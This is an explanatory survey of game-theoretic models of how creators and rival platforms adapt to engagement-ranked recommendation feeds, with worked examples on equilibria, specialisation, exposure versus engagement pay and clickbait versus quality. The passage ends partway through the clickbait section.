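# Competition among engagement-driven recommendation systems and the creators who adapt to them

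## What a single-system analysis leaves out

A recommendation system is software that chooses which items each user of an online service sees, usually by predicting a score for every item and showing the highest-scoring ones. Such systems run the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X. Most are engagement-driven, meaning that the score predicts measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, shares and comments. Creators (anyone who produces content and gains from having it recommended, including publishers and automated producers) respond to the ranking by changing what they make, and rival platforms respond by changing their own rankings to win users. Economists studied similar problems for shops, and later for radio and television, long before computer scientists studied them for feeds, and the modern theory borrows a good deal from the economists' work.

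### How an engagement-ranked feed works

X is a convenient example because it publishes the code for its For You feed along with a description. The software gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a search over everyone else's posts. One model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the system relies on these predictions and no longer on hand-designed features.

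The weights matter a great deal. In 2023, Twitter (now X) released an earlier version of its code, and Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a file that appeared to list them. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that, taken at face value, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75. Anyone who wrote for a living on Twitter and learned those numbers had a good reason to start arguments.

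*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the simple geometry that predictions usually rest on. In the classic version, the system learns a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers for each user and a list of the same length for each item. It scores an item for a user by taking the inner product of their lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Users and items can then be treated as vectors in one shared space, where an item scores well with users whose vectors point in a similar direction. The current standard design computes the lists with two neural networks but uses the same geometry.

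### What stays fixed, and what moves

A single-system analysis evaluates one recommendation system while holding the available content and all rival systems fixed. For example, an engineer might compare two rankings by running both over the same catalogue. This is the normal approach. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) states that most research, and most practical systems of any importance, optimise recommendations for one user at a time without regard to effects on anyone else. Most simulators also ignore creators' decisions and treat the content on the platform as given, according to *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

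Ignoring how creators adapt is probably harmless when the change is small. If a platform tries a new ranking on one percent of its users for a week, hardly any creator will notice, let alone change what they make. But the test can mislead for the same reason. Once the platform launches the ranking for everybody, creators have a reason to adapt, and they start making content that the test never included. De Pasquale and colleagues report that creators usually shift towards formats and topics known for high engagement, some of them emotionally charged or sensational.

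Competition between platforms is the other feedback that a single-system analysis leaves out. A platform that retunes its feed to hold attention longer takes time from its competitors, who can retune theirs in response, so a forecast that assumes they won't change goes wrong. This rivalry does not necessarily benefit users. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, modelled software agents that compare several platforms' recommendations on a user's behalf, and found that access to more platforms does not always leave the user better off. The platforms exaggerate when they describe their items, the agent can check only the items its user has consumed, and the exaggeration can cancel the gain from wider choice. The researchers also identified conditions on resources and reporting under which users do end up better off than they started.

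### Engagement and user welfare

Platforms can measure engagement, but engagement can differ from user welfare, which is how well off users are by their own considered valuation. This can happen even when a platform's owners only want users to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. Refilling would have been fine if the bowl had held salad, but the guest who ate the chips may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

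The user in the model has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to each item and, with probability p, carries the user straight on to the next one. Otherwise, a thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Once the thoughtful self has had enough, the session still continues for p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, which is one item at p = 0.5 and nine at p = 0.9. A platform that changed its content to raise p from 0.5 to 0.9, with nothing else changed, would record longer sessions and make its users worse off, at least until the thoughtful self decided not to open the app at all. Engagement and preference also appear to differ in practice. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

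Much of the theory assumes away this gap between engagement and welfare. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), which models creators competing on quality, sets a user's utility equal to the quality of the content they consume. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) defines a user's utility as expected engagement, so the creators' total utility equals the users' total by definition. In models like these, a gain for users means only that engagement rises. Whether welfare also rises depends on how much of the content benefits the users who engage with it.

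Acharya and colleagues distinguish engagement from exposure, which is the number or share of users who are shown a creator's content, however much they like it. Creators rewarded for exposure care only about having their content shown, while those rewarded for engagement also care how well it suits the people who see it.

### Equilibrium and its cost

The models represent the end point of this adaptation as a Nash equilibrium, a standard concept from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own choice, but the outcome need not be good for anybody.

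Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, give an example with two creators and three users. The system shows each user the item that suits that user best, and a creator earns one unit per user reached. Creator 2 has a single item, which gives the three users satisfaction of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Creator 1 can choose between two items. The first gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. It wins only the third user, and total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. The second gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. It is worse than the first for two of the three users, but it narrowly beats creator 2's item for the second and third users. Creator 1 earns more with the second item and so chooses it, which lowers total satisfaction to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0.

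The price of anarchy measures that loss as the best achievable total welfare divided by the total welfare at the worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and here it is 2.6/2.0 = 1.3. Theorists have proved upper limits on the ratio for classes of creator games.

Some games have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which everyone makes a definite choice. In another game from the same paper, two creators choose among three items, and under the same best-match rule each item beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Whichever item one creator settles on, the other can choose the item that beats it. The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which participants choose at random with fixed probabilities, here one third for each item. The two creators then make the same item a third of the time, and when they do, one of the three users gets nothing of value.

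### Two sellers on one street

These models descend from *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929), in which two sellers of the same good choose where to set up shop on a street. Buyers are spread evenly along the street, and each has to carry the goods home.

If we ignore prices for now and seller A stands somewhat left of the middle, seller B does best right next to A on the longer side, since everyone on that side is then closer to B. A then has the same reason to move to the other side of B. They stop moving when both are at the midpoint, each serving half the street. Some buyers then walk half the length of the street, and the average walk is a quarter of it. If the sellers stood at the one-quarter and three-quarter points instead, each would still serve half the street, but the longest walk would be a quarter of its length and the average an eighth. Competition therefore doubles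 the average walk without gaining either seller any buyers.

Hotelling used the street to stand for any difference in taste. The sellers could be cider merchants choosing how sweet to make their cider, or the Republican and Democratic parties writing their platforms, and buyers everywhere would meet what he called "an excessive sameness". He also expected a third seller to join the cluster, though three sellers would serve the public best at one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths of the way along the street. With prices fixed, however, three sellers never settle. The outer two squeeze the middle one until it jumps to the outside, and then the squeezing starts again.

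Hotelling's argument that sellers move close together has a flaw, because his sellers also set prices. d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that when two sellers stand close together, each can undercut the other and take all the customers, so no stable pair of prices exists. The same paper shows that if the cost of travel instead grows with the square of distance, stable prices exist wherever the sellers stand, and the sellers move as far apart as they can. This objection matters less for feeds than for shops, because creators in a free feed mostly don't compete on price. Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005), in *The media and advertising*, make the corresponding point that two broadcasters who care only about audience size both pick the same programme in the middle. The objection still applies to some extent, since viewers dislike advertisements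 and a heavier load of them works rather like a higher price.

### Worse than what?

The claim that competition makes things worse requires a baseline. The literature uses at least three, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same market.

The forecast benchmark is the outcome an analyst would predict by holding content and rival systems fixed. It is a better test of the analyst's method than of how well the market serves users. If creators' reactions lower welfare below the forecast, the single-system analysis was too optimistic, but users may still be better off than under any feasible alternative.

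The planner benchmark is the best outcome that someone in control of every choice could reach. Boutilier and colleagues describe this planner as an "omnipotent" recommender that can place each creator anywhere in the shared space of users and items. The planner looks for the arrangement that gives users the greatest total benefit when each user sees the best-matching creator, which is the same kind of problem as deciding where to build a fixed number of warehouses. Hotelling's one-quarter and three-quarter points are the solution for two sellers on a street. The price of anarchy measures the distance from this benchmark. No real platform has such powers, so falling short is normal and doesn't by itself show that any available policy would do better.

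The monopoly benchmark is what a single platform without rivals would deliver. It is the relevant benchmark for a regulator reviewing a merger, and the one on which intuition is least reliable. Anderson and Gabszewicz describe a model that Peter Steiner published in 1952. Suppose that 67% of viewers will watch only game shows and the rest only sports. Two competing channels both show game shows, because half of 67% is slightly more than 33%. A monopolist with two channels gains nothing by taking viewers from itself, so it puts sports on the second channel and everybody has something to watch. Anderson and Coate (1999) added advertising to the analysis in *Market Provision of Broadcasting* and likewise concluded that monopoly may produce more total benefit than competition.

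That result depends on viewers who switch off when they can't have their favourite. In 1977 Jack Beebe assumed instead that everyone would put up with a game show if nothing else were on. The monopolist then has no reason to make a second kind of programme, while competing channels diversify to draw viewers from each other. Evidence from American radio gives some support to Steiner. Congress relaxed the limits on local station ownership in 1996, and a standard index of ownership concentration rose by almost 65% between 1993 and 1997. *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting* compares 243 radio markets in those two years and reports that concentration reduced the entry of stations and increased the variety of programming. Variety is only part of welfare, however. Radio also differs from platforms in that a radio owner decides what its stations play, while a platform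 can only rank what independent creators choose to make.

### Eight sports fans and two travel fans

A toy example shows how the benchmarks differ. Eight of a platform's ten users want only sports, and the other two want only travel. Each creator picks one topic and splits its audience equally with the other creators who picked it. Welfare is the number of users who find something on the topic they want, so the example treats engagement and welfare as the same thing.

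With three creators, all of them choose sports, leaving travel fans with nothing. Each creator gets 8/3 users (about 2.67), while one who switched to travel would get only 2. No other split is stable, because a lone travel creator with 2 users would gain by joining the other two in sports.

If all five creators made sports content, each would get 8/5 = 1.6, so one moves to travel and gets 2. The four who remain in sports also get 2 each. No one has a reason to move again, since a second creator in travel would get 1 and a fifth in sports would get 1.6, and all ten users find something. With four creators all in sports, each gets 2 and would also get 2 by switching to travel, so the 4–0 and 3–1 splits are both equilibria.

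| Creators | Equilibrium (sports–travel) | Users with something to watch | Planner's best | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–0 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3–0 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4–0 or 3–1 | 8 or 10 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Acharya and colleagues prove the general rule for users with a single interest. In equilibrium, no topic can have more creators per fan than another topic would have after gaining one more creator. For five creators split 4–1 between topics with 8 and 2 fans, this means 4/8 ≤ 2/2 and 1/2 ≤ 5/8, and both hold. Creators end up spread across topics roughly in proportion to the fans, which helps minorities only when creators are plentiful.

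A forecast that holds creators' content fixed can be too high or too low. Suppose that, before exposure brings them any reward, two creators make sports content and one makes travel content. The forecast is that a well-matched feed will satisfy all ten users. But the travel creator then switches to sports for the bigger share available there, and the feed satisfies only eight. Now suppose five creators all start in sports. The forecast is eight satisfied users, but one creator switches to travel and the feed satisfies all ten.

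A monopoly that employed the three creators and earned money per user reached would put one of them on travel and reach all ten users. A monopoly platform that merely hosts them and keeps the same sharing rule still reaches only eight, leaving the travel fans unserved. If those fans would settle for sports when there is no travel, Beebe's logic applies. The employer reaches all ten with sports alone and never pays for a travel programme, whereas independent creators no longer all choose sports once there are six of them, because each would get 10/6 users from sports and one could get 2 by switching to travel. Dividing the ten users between two platforms changes the arithmetic, because a creator may then have to choose a platform as well as a topic.

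## Creators who choose a topic and a quality level: when content converges and when it spreads

In the example from Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz in the previous section, a creator picked the item that narrowly beat its rival's, and users got a total satisfaction of 2.0 when 2.6 was possible. That outcome was stable because neither creator wanted to change anything. Some games have no stable outcome, and the theory predicts that creators in those games will keep changing what they make.

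### Why showing the best match can leave no stable outcome

The same paper's rock-paper-scissors game has this problem. With illustrative numbers, the three users value the three items like this:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Item B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Item C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

A gentler ranking that gives the runner-up some exposure doesn't break the cycle. Suppose one creator offers A and the other offers B. User 2 gets A because B is worthless to them, and user 1 gets B because A is worthless to them, so the creators compete only for user 3. If the ranking shows user 3 the better item, B, on 51% of visits, the creator with B expects 1.51 users and the creator with A expects 1.49. The creator with A would do better by switching to C, which has the same slim advantage over B. The creator with B would then do better by switching to A, and the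 cycle continues. Copying the rival doesn't end it, because two identical items bring each creator at most 1.5 users.

The chase ends only if user 3's item is chosen by a fair coin flip, regardless of which item is better. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove more generally that no ranking can always show something, treat creators fairly and guarantee a pure equilibrium. Their fairness conditions are modest. The ranking must never show a user a worthless item, must give equally good items equal chances, must give the best item a better chance than any other, and must not let one user's recommendations depend on who else is on the platform. Their own proposal, the Shapley mediator, meets these conditions and guarantees a pure equilibrium, but it sometimes shows nothing.

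In web search, publishers tend to copy pages that ranked highly in the past, and a search engine can counter this by varying its results. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) studies two common ways of doing so. One favours pages that cover aspects of the query the higher-ranked pages missed, and the other penalises pages that resemble those above them. Under either method there may be no equilibrium, in which case publishers keep rewriting their pages. The paper also constructs varied rankings that do guarantee an equilibrium.

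### Exposure games

Real creators can make small changes, such as shifting a video a little towards comedy or making an article slightly more technical, rather than choosing from a list of three items. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, let creators do this by placing an item anywhere in the shared space of users and items. They call the model an exposure game because each creator's only goal is to maximize the share of users who see their item.

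Every item's vector has length 1. Without some such limit, a creator could win everybody by making its numbers bigger. So a creator chooses a direction, which stands for a topic or a blend of topics, and has no say over quality. The system shows user c the item of creator i with probability

p_i(c) = exp(⟨c, s_i⟩/τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(⟨c, s_j⟩/τ)

where ⟨c, s_i⟩ is the item's inner-product score for the user and the sum runs over all creators. This is the softmax formula, which YouTube's engineers have used directly. The number τ is its temperature, and it sets how much a lead in score matters. Suppose a user's scores for two items are 0.9 and 0.6. At a temperature of 0.1 the system shows the better item 95% of the time. At a temperature of 1 this drops to 57%, and at 10 it is barely more than half. At zero the system always shows the best match. A higher temperature can stand for deliberate randomness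 in the ranking, for the attention that lower positions on the page receive, or for users who are themselves unpredictable.

The simplest exposure game has two creators, two dimensions, no negative coordinates and a best-match ranking. It is Hotelling's model of competition along a street, with the street bent into a quarter-circle, and in a pure equilibrium both creators are at the median user. Hron and colleagues show that this stability doesn't survive small changes to the set-up.

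For example, there is no pure equilibrium when two creators compete under the best-match ranking for three users spaced 120 degrees apart on a full circle. Wherever creator 1 stands, creator 2 can win the two users whom creator 1 serves worst by choosing a point between them, and creator 1 can do the same to creator 2. In a pure equilibrium each would therefore need at least two thirds of the users, which is impossible. The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each creator picks one of the three users at random and makes exactly what that user wants. Each then expects half the audience, while a creator who aims between two users expects only four ninths. There is also no pure equilibrium when three users have unrelated tastes, even without negative numbers.

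Randomness in the ranking doesn't guarantee stability either. Suppose two thirds of users want only sports, the rest want only travel, and two creators can blend the topics. Under the softmax formula, a pure equilibrium is possible only if both creators make the same blend of two parts sports to one part travel, which matches the average user. At a temperature of 1, a creator who switched from that blend to pure sports would fall from 50% of users to 48%. At 0.05, the same switch would raise the creator's share to 59%, so there is no pure equilibrium. For example, both creators making pure sports wouldn't be stable at that temperature, because one could tilt its item nine degrees towards travel and reach 61% of users by taking nearly all the travel fans and keeping 44% of the sports fans.

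### Why exploration draws creators to the average user

A recommendation system explores when it shows users something other than its best guess in order to learn more about their tastes. If the content is fixed, some exploration is necessary for the best long-run results. In an exposure game, however, heavy exploration makes niche content less worthwhile to produce, even though one might expect it to help niche creators by showing work that users would otherwise rarely see.

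If the system shows a creator's item to a user with probability p, a small rise in the item's score for that user increases p in proportion to p(1 − p)/τ, where τ is the temperature. This effect is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the system almost always or almost never shows the item to that user. At a low temperature, most users are at one of those two extremes. The creator therefore has reason to focus on the few users in between, and often does best by finding a badly served group and defending it against other creators.

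At a high temperature, a creator's choice of content barely changes who sees it. With ten creators, p stays near 0.1 for every user and every item, so p(1 − p) stays near 0.09. Each user's influence on the creator's choice then depends only on that user's vector, and the combined influence points towards the average user. A travel creator who serves travel fans perfectly gains little, because the system keeps sending those fans to other creators. Hron and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, there is a temperature above which it is an approximate equilibrium for everyone to make content for the average user, meaning that no creator can gain more than the tolerance by switching. The theorem requires a nonzero average vector, and convergence takes a higher temperature when there are more creators or when users' tastes point in opposite directions.

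This pull is weak, though. Dividing by τ shrinks every possible gain, and as τ grows without bound, exposure stops depending on content at all, so any arrangement is an equilibrium. A creator who slightly prefers making travel videos, or finds them slightly cheaper to make, might well ignore such a small incentive. The result is better evidence that exploration removes the reward for serving a niche than that it would force every creator into the middle.

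Creators don't serve niches perfectly at low temperatures either. They may position themselves close to a group of users but slightly toward the nearest rival, which Hron and colleagues call "protective positioning". This resembles the clustering of Hotelling's sellers, except that the creators stay well apart.

### An audit on film and music data

A platform can learn little from small-scale tests about how creators will adapt to a new ranking, and it can't put creators into separate test groups without restricting who sees their work. Hron and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms simulate the exposure game before launch. They tried this on two public datasets, MovieLens, with film ratings from 943 users, and LastFM, with music data from 13,698 users.

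They first trained ordinary recommendation models on the data, using either 3 or 50 numbers to describe each user. Then they let 10 or 100 simulated creators adjust their items in small steps until the items stopped changing. This procedure can find only local equilibria, in which no creator gains from a small change but one might still gain from switching to a distant topic.

At a temperature of 1, the creators bunched together on both datasets, regardless of the number of creators or dimensions. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01, they spread out, though some small groups ended up at the same point. The method may have produced some of these groups, because the simulated creators move simultaneously, and any two that meet make the same moves from then on and can never separate.

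On MovieLens, where 71% of users are male, a model with 50 dimensions gave creators more reason to target men than a model with 3 did, probably because a more detailed model allows finer targeting. On LastFM, more dimensions likewise rewarded content typical of male artists.

The audit shows what a ranking would reward if creators knew exactly how it worked and could place their items wherever they liked. It contains no observations of real creators. YouTube's creators can't see any vectors, but they have detailed statistics about their audiences and watch what works for others. Hron and colleagues consider the assumption imperfect but not unreasonable for the popular channels that receive most of the traffic.

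### When better content costs more

Creators also decide how much effort to put in. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) adds this choice to a similar model by letting an item's vector have any length. The vector's direction is the item's genre, and its length is the item's quality. Doubling the length doubles the score that every user gives the item. An item of quality q costs q^β to make, where β is at least 1, so doubling the quality doubles the cost if β is 1 and multiplies it by eight if β is 3. The cost doesn't depend on the size of the audience, since copying a digital item is nearly free. The system always shows each user the item with the highest score for that user, and a creator's profit is one unit per user shown its item, minus the cost of making it.

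This game never has a pure equilibrium. If two creators tie for a user, either can win that user by making its item slightly better. If nobody ties, a creator who is winning users can cut its costs by making its item slightly worse. A mixed equilibrium, in which creators choose at random, always exists. With one user, two creators and β = 2, each creator draws a quality between 0 and 1, and the probability that it falls below any level q is q². An item of quality q then wins with probability q² and costs q², so every choice yields zero profit on average and no creator has a reason to prefer one over another.

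The pressure to improve comes from the ranking, so a different ranking could remove it. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that matches each viewer to their preferred category regardless of quality. Viewers get relevant content, but creators have no reason to make an effort, so quality collapses. Requiring content to meet a minimum quality before it is shown can restore the incentive.

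### Where specialisation begins

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, specialisation means that creators' random choices cover more than one genre. Whether this happens depends on how hard it is to please different people with the same item.

Suppose a sports fan and a travel fan have unrelated tastes, so their vectors are at a right angle. An item that scores v with only the sports fan has length v and costs v^β. An item that scores v with both fans needs v in both entries, so by Pythagoras its length is √2 × v and its cost is (√2 × v)^β, or 2^(β/2) × v^β. Winning twice the audience therefore costs the creator 2^(β/2) times as much.

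| β | Cost of pleasing both, as a multiple of pleasing one | Audience, as a multiple | Cheaper per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | Broad item |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 | Specialised item |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Specialised item |

A creator does better with the broad item when 2^(β/2) is below 2, which means β is below 2, and does better by specialising when β is above 2.

The same threshold holds when creators compete. Suppose all creators make broad items. They push quality up until an item of quality q wins both fans with probability q^β/2, which brings in q^β and just covers the cost. Now one creator makes a pure sports item of quality q. It gives up on the travel fan, but the sports fan likes it as much as a broad item of quality √2 × q, so it wins the sports fan with probability 2^(β/2) × q^β/2, as long as q is small enough to keep this below 1. Its profit is q^β × (2^(β/2)/2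 − 1). This is positive exactly when β is above 2, and then the broad items can't be an equilibrium.

If the fans' tastes overlap, one item can please both groups at a lower cost, so creators specialise only if cost rises more steeply with quality. For two equally large groups whose taste vectors are at an angle θ, the threshold steepness is 2/(1 − cos θ), which is 2 at a right angle, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. If the groups want the same thing, creators never specialise, however steeply cost rises.

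Jagadeesan and colleagues also give an exact condition for any collection of users. For each item that a creator could make for one unit of money, they list the scores users would give it and raise each score to the power β. They then multiply the numbers in each list together. Creators can all make the same genre if no weighted average of these lists has a larger product than the best single list. For the sports and travel fans at β = 4, the broad item scores 0.71 with each fan, which becomes 0.25 when raised to the fourth power, for a product of about 0.06. An even average of the lists for a pure sports item and a pure travel item has 0.5 for each fan and a larger product of 0.25, so creators specialise. At β = 1, the broad item's product is 0.5 and the average's is still 0.25, so creators don't specialise.

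The threshold is often near 2 when there are many users with varied tastes. In tests on MovieLens, it generally fell as the researchers used more numbers to describe each user, because longer descriptions capture more differences between people. A platform can therefore influence how varied its creators' work is by changing the length of these descriptions, which its engineers may think of as a purely technical setting. The tests estimated the threshold but not the β that film-makers actually face, so we can't tell from the model which side of the threshold a real market is on.

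When all creators make the same genre, they settle on the one that maximises the product of users' scores, which is generally not the genre of the average user. Maximising the product gives more weight to users whose scores would otherwise be very low. For example, with two sports fans for every travel fan, unit-quality content in this genre scores 0.58 with the travel fan, compared with 0.45 for content aimed at the average user.

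### Why the number of creators doesn't matter, and why specialists earn a profit

The threshold here does not depend on the number of creators. This differs from the toy example at the end of the previous section, where travel fans got nothing until enough creators had crowded into sports.

Creators in the toy example split an audience equally, so each newcomer reduces everyone's income until someone leaves. When creators compete on quality instead, two in the same genre are enough to push profit to zero, and more entrants can't make the genre any less attractive. As more creators enter, each spends less on quality on average because its chance of winning is smaller, but the best of its rivals remains exactly as hard to beat. A creator considering specialising has to beat only that best rival, so the calculation is the same with 2 creators as with 200.

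The number of creators affects what specialised content looks like. With two equal groups of users and finitely many creators, an equilibrium above the threshold can't have a finite number of genres. Creators blend sports and travel in infinitely many proportions, since none of them knows what the others will make. An equilibrium with just two genres becomes possible only in the limit, as the number of creators grows to infinity. Those genres are pure sports and pure travel if the groups' tastes are unrelated, but each leans a little towards the other group if their tastes overlap.

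Specialists can also make money. With two creators, two users with unrelated tastes and β above 2, there is an equilibrium in which both creators spend 2/β on quality and choose their blend of sports and travel at random. Adding more sports raises a creator's chance of winning the sports fan and lowers its chance of winning the travel fan, but the two chances always add up to one, so each creator wins one user on average. Its expected profit is therefore 1 − 2/β, which is 1/3 at β = 3 and 1/2 at β = 4.

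The profit exists because creators are often aiming at different people. If everybody makes the same genre, a slightly better item wins every user, so a creator who holds back on quality risks losing them all. If a rival has probably chosen a different genre, extra quality wins fewer additional users, so creators stop improving their items sooner. Specialisation therefore gives users content closer to their tastes but perhaps of lower quality, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open which effect is larger. The profit shrinks in a crowded market, because all creators together can't earn more than one unit per user.

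### Paying for engagement instead of exposure

In Acharya and colleagues' model, a creator's reward is engagement, calculated as the chance that a user sees the item multiplied by how well it suits that user. The model also limits creators differently, by giving each a fixed budget of effort to divide among topics, with shares that add up to at most 1.

Their main theorem is that, if an equilibrium exists, every creator puts its entire budget into one feature, meaning one entry in the list of numbers that describes an item. Under this scheme, a better match makes the system more likely to show the item and makes the user engage more when it does, so the reward grows faster than the match. Suppose each of two topics has one fan and one fully committed rival, and the system shows items in proportion to how well they match the user. A creator that puts everything into sports has a match of 1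 with the sports fan and a one in two chance of reaching that fan, so it earns 0.5. A creator that splits its effort evenly has a match of 0.5 with each fan and a one in three chance of reaching each, so it earns 0.17 from each fan, or 0.33 in total. Under the softmax formula, the proof also requires enough competitors.

Creators can each focus on one feature without specialising, because they may all choose the same one. In simulations with 100 creators and user data from MovieLens, they all chose the same feature at a temperature of 100, when the ranking was close to random. Specialisation first appeared at a temperature of around 10 and was strongest at 0.01. These temperatures aren't directly comparable with those in Hron and colleagues' audit, because the two models scale their vectors differently. Engagement was also highest at the lowest temperature.

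That engagement comes with less stability. Acharya and colleagues searched for pure equilibria in 360 MovieLens games that differed in the number of creators, the number of features and the random starting point. In each game, creators took turns switching to their best feature until none of them wanted to move. Under the full softmax ranking, the search succeeded in all 360 games at temperatures of 0.1 and above, and in 342 at 0.01. Under a strict best-match ranking, it succeeded in only 269. A failed search doesn't prove that no equilibrium exists, but the pattern fits the earlier counter-examples, in which a ranking sensitive to small leads gives creators a reason to keep moving. Since most games settled even under the strict ranking, the results also suggest that those counter-examples describe a minority of cases.

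### Why the models disagree about convergence

Much of the disagreement comes from how much an item's score on each topic falls when it covers more than one. If an item must have length 1, as in Hron and colleagues' exposure game, an even blend of two topics scores 0.71 on each. If shares must add up to 1, as in Acharya and colleagues' game, it scores only 0.5 on each. Under a nearly random ranking, both models predict that all creators make the same kind of item, but they differ on which kind. With two sports fans for every travel fan, creators in the exposure game all make a blend that gives travel fans something, while those in Acharya and colleagues' game all make pure sports.

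The results of Jagadeesan and colleagues' model depend on the same choice. If an item's length is the sum of its entries instead of the Pythagorean length, the threshold for unrelated tastes drops from 2 to 1, and any cost that rises faster than quality leads to specialisation. If only the largest entry counts, adding a second topic does not raise the cost, and creators never specialise. The right version probably varies by medium. A newspaper can add a travel section without making its sports pages worse, but a three-minute video about both topics may not please anyone.

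The two pay schemes also differ in how much a creator earns from a badly served user. Under exposure pay, a travel fan who is shown sports counts as much as a sports fan, much like Beebe's viewers who would put up with a game show. Under engagement pay, that fan earns the creator little, so creators have more reason to look for people who really want what they make. Most of the platforms in this report rank by predicted engagement, but creators' income can still depend on views, so a creator may face a mixture of the two.

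"Specialisation" also means different things across the models. Acharya and colleagues mean that particular creators settle on particular topics, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues mean that each creator randomises over several genres, so two creators may still make nearly the same thing. Jagadeesan and colleagues treat this randomness as a stand-in for differences between creators, and they expect that real differences in cost would strengthen specialisation. I think that follows only if creators' strengths lie in different topics, because a creator with lower costs in every topic has no particular reason to pick a niche.

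All of these models assume that users have nowhere else to go. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) drops that assumption by letting consumers turn to an AI system that summarises many sources. In its model, producers divide the limited room in each piece of content between information that everybody values and information for a particular audience. An unreliable AI system changes nothing. Once the system is good enough to threaten producers, they cut their prices but leave their content alone. When it becomes better still, it draws away the consumers who were least well matched to any producer. Producers had been including broadly useful information to reach those consumers, so they now shift towards the audience that remains, and their content becomes less alike. The effect is weaker when more producers compete.

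## Clickbait against quality under engagement ranking

In the models so far, creators compete for recommendations only by improving an item or moving it closer to somebody's taste. Creators can also write a misleading headline or pick a needless fight, which brings in clicks and comments but leaves users worse off. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much quality and how much gaming to put into an item, where gaming means effort that raises engagement and lowers user welfare.

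### The model

The paper's main example is linear:

- user utility = quality − gaming/t + α
- engagement = quality + gaming
- cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

The number t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is how much an item made with no effort is worth to the user, compared with doing something else. The effort gaming takes relative to quality is γ, which is between 0 and 1, so gaming is always the easier way to get engagement. The example is loosely based on Twitter, which counted plain retweets and quote retweets together. A creator can spend hours checking facts to earn plain retweets, or seconds making a few words more offensive to attract quote retweets.

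Creators choose their items before a user arrives. The platform excludes any item that would give this user negative utility and shows the remaining item with the highest engagement score, and that item's creator earns one unit. "Quality" here is one ingredient of an item, not a measure of how much users enjoy it, so a high-quality article with enough clickbait can still have very low utility.

### Why quality and gaming rise together

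Suppose that t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.5. An item with 1 unit of quality and 1 of gaming has an engagement score of 2, costs the creator 1.5 and gives the user a utility of 1. If the creator replaces half a unit of quality with half a unit of gaming, the score is still 2, but the cost falls to 1.25 and the user's utility falls to 0. Replacing any more quality would make the user's utility negative, and the user would refuse the item.

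To reach a score of 3, the creator now has to increase both quality and gaming, to totals of 1 and 2 units. Every item worth making therefore has quality equal to gaming/t − α, or zero if that is negative, so items with more gaming have at least as much quality. Immorlica and colleagues call the two complements, because users tolerate a lot of clickbait only when the content is also good.

### Identical users, with numbers

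As in Jagadeesan and colleagues' quality game, creators choose at random in equilibrium, because a rival could narrowly beat any fixed choice. Suppose there are two creators, all users have t = 1 and α = 1, and gaming costs nothing. Each creator then picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and sets gaming one unit higher than quality. An item of quality 0.7 costs 0.7 and wins 70% of the time, so it breaks even, as does every other choice.

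If γ is 0.5, each creator makes an item with zero quality half of the time. The rest of the time, the item has some quality, up to 1/3. The table uses the paper's formulas to give averages for the item the user sees in this case.

| Ranking | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, γ = 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 2.03 | 0.003 |
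| By engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When gaming takes effort, this is the only equilibrium in which all creators behave alike, but there are others in which their behavior differs. With three creators, for example, one can make no effort while the other two compete.

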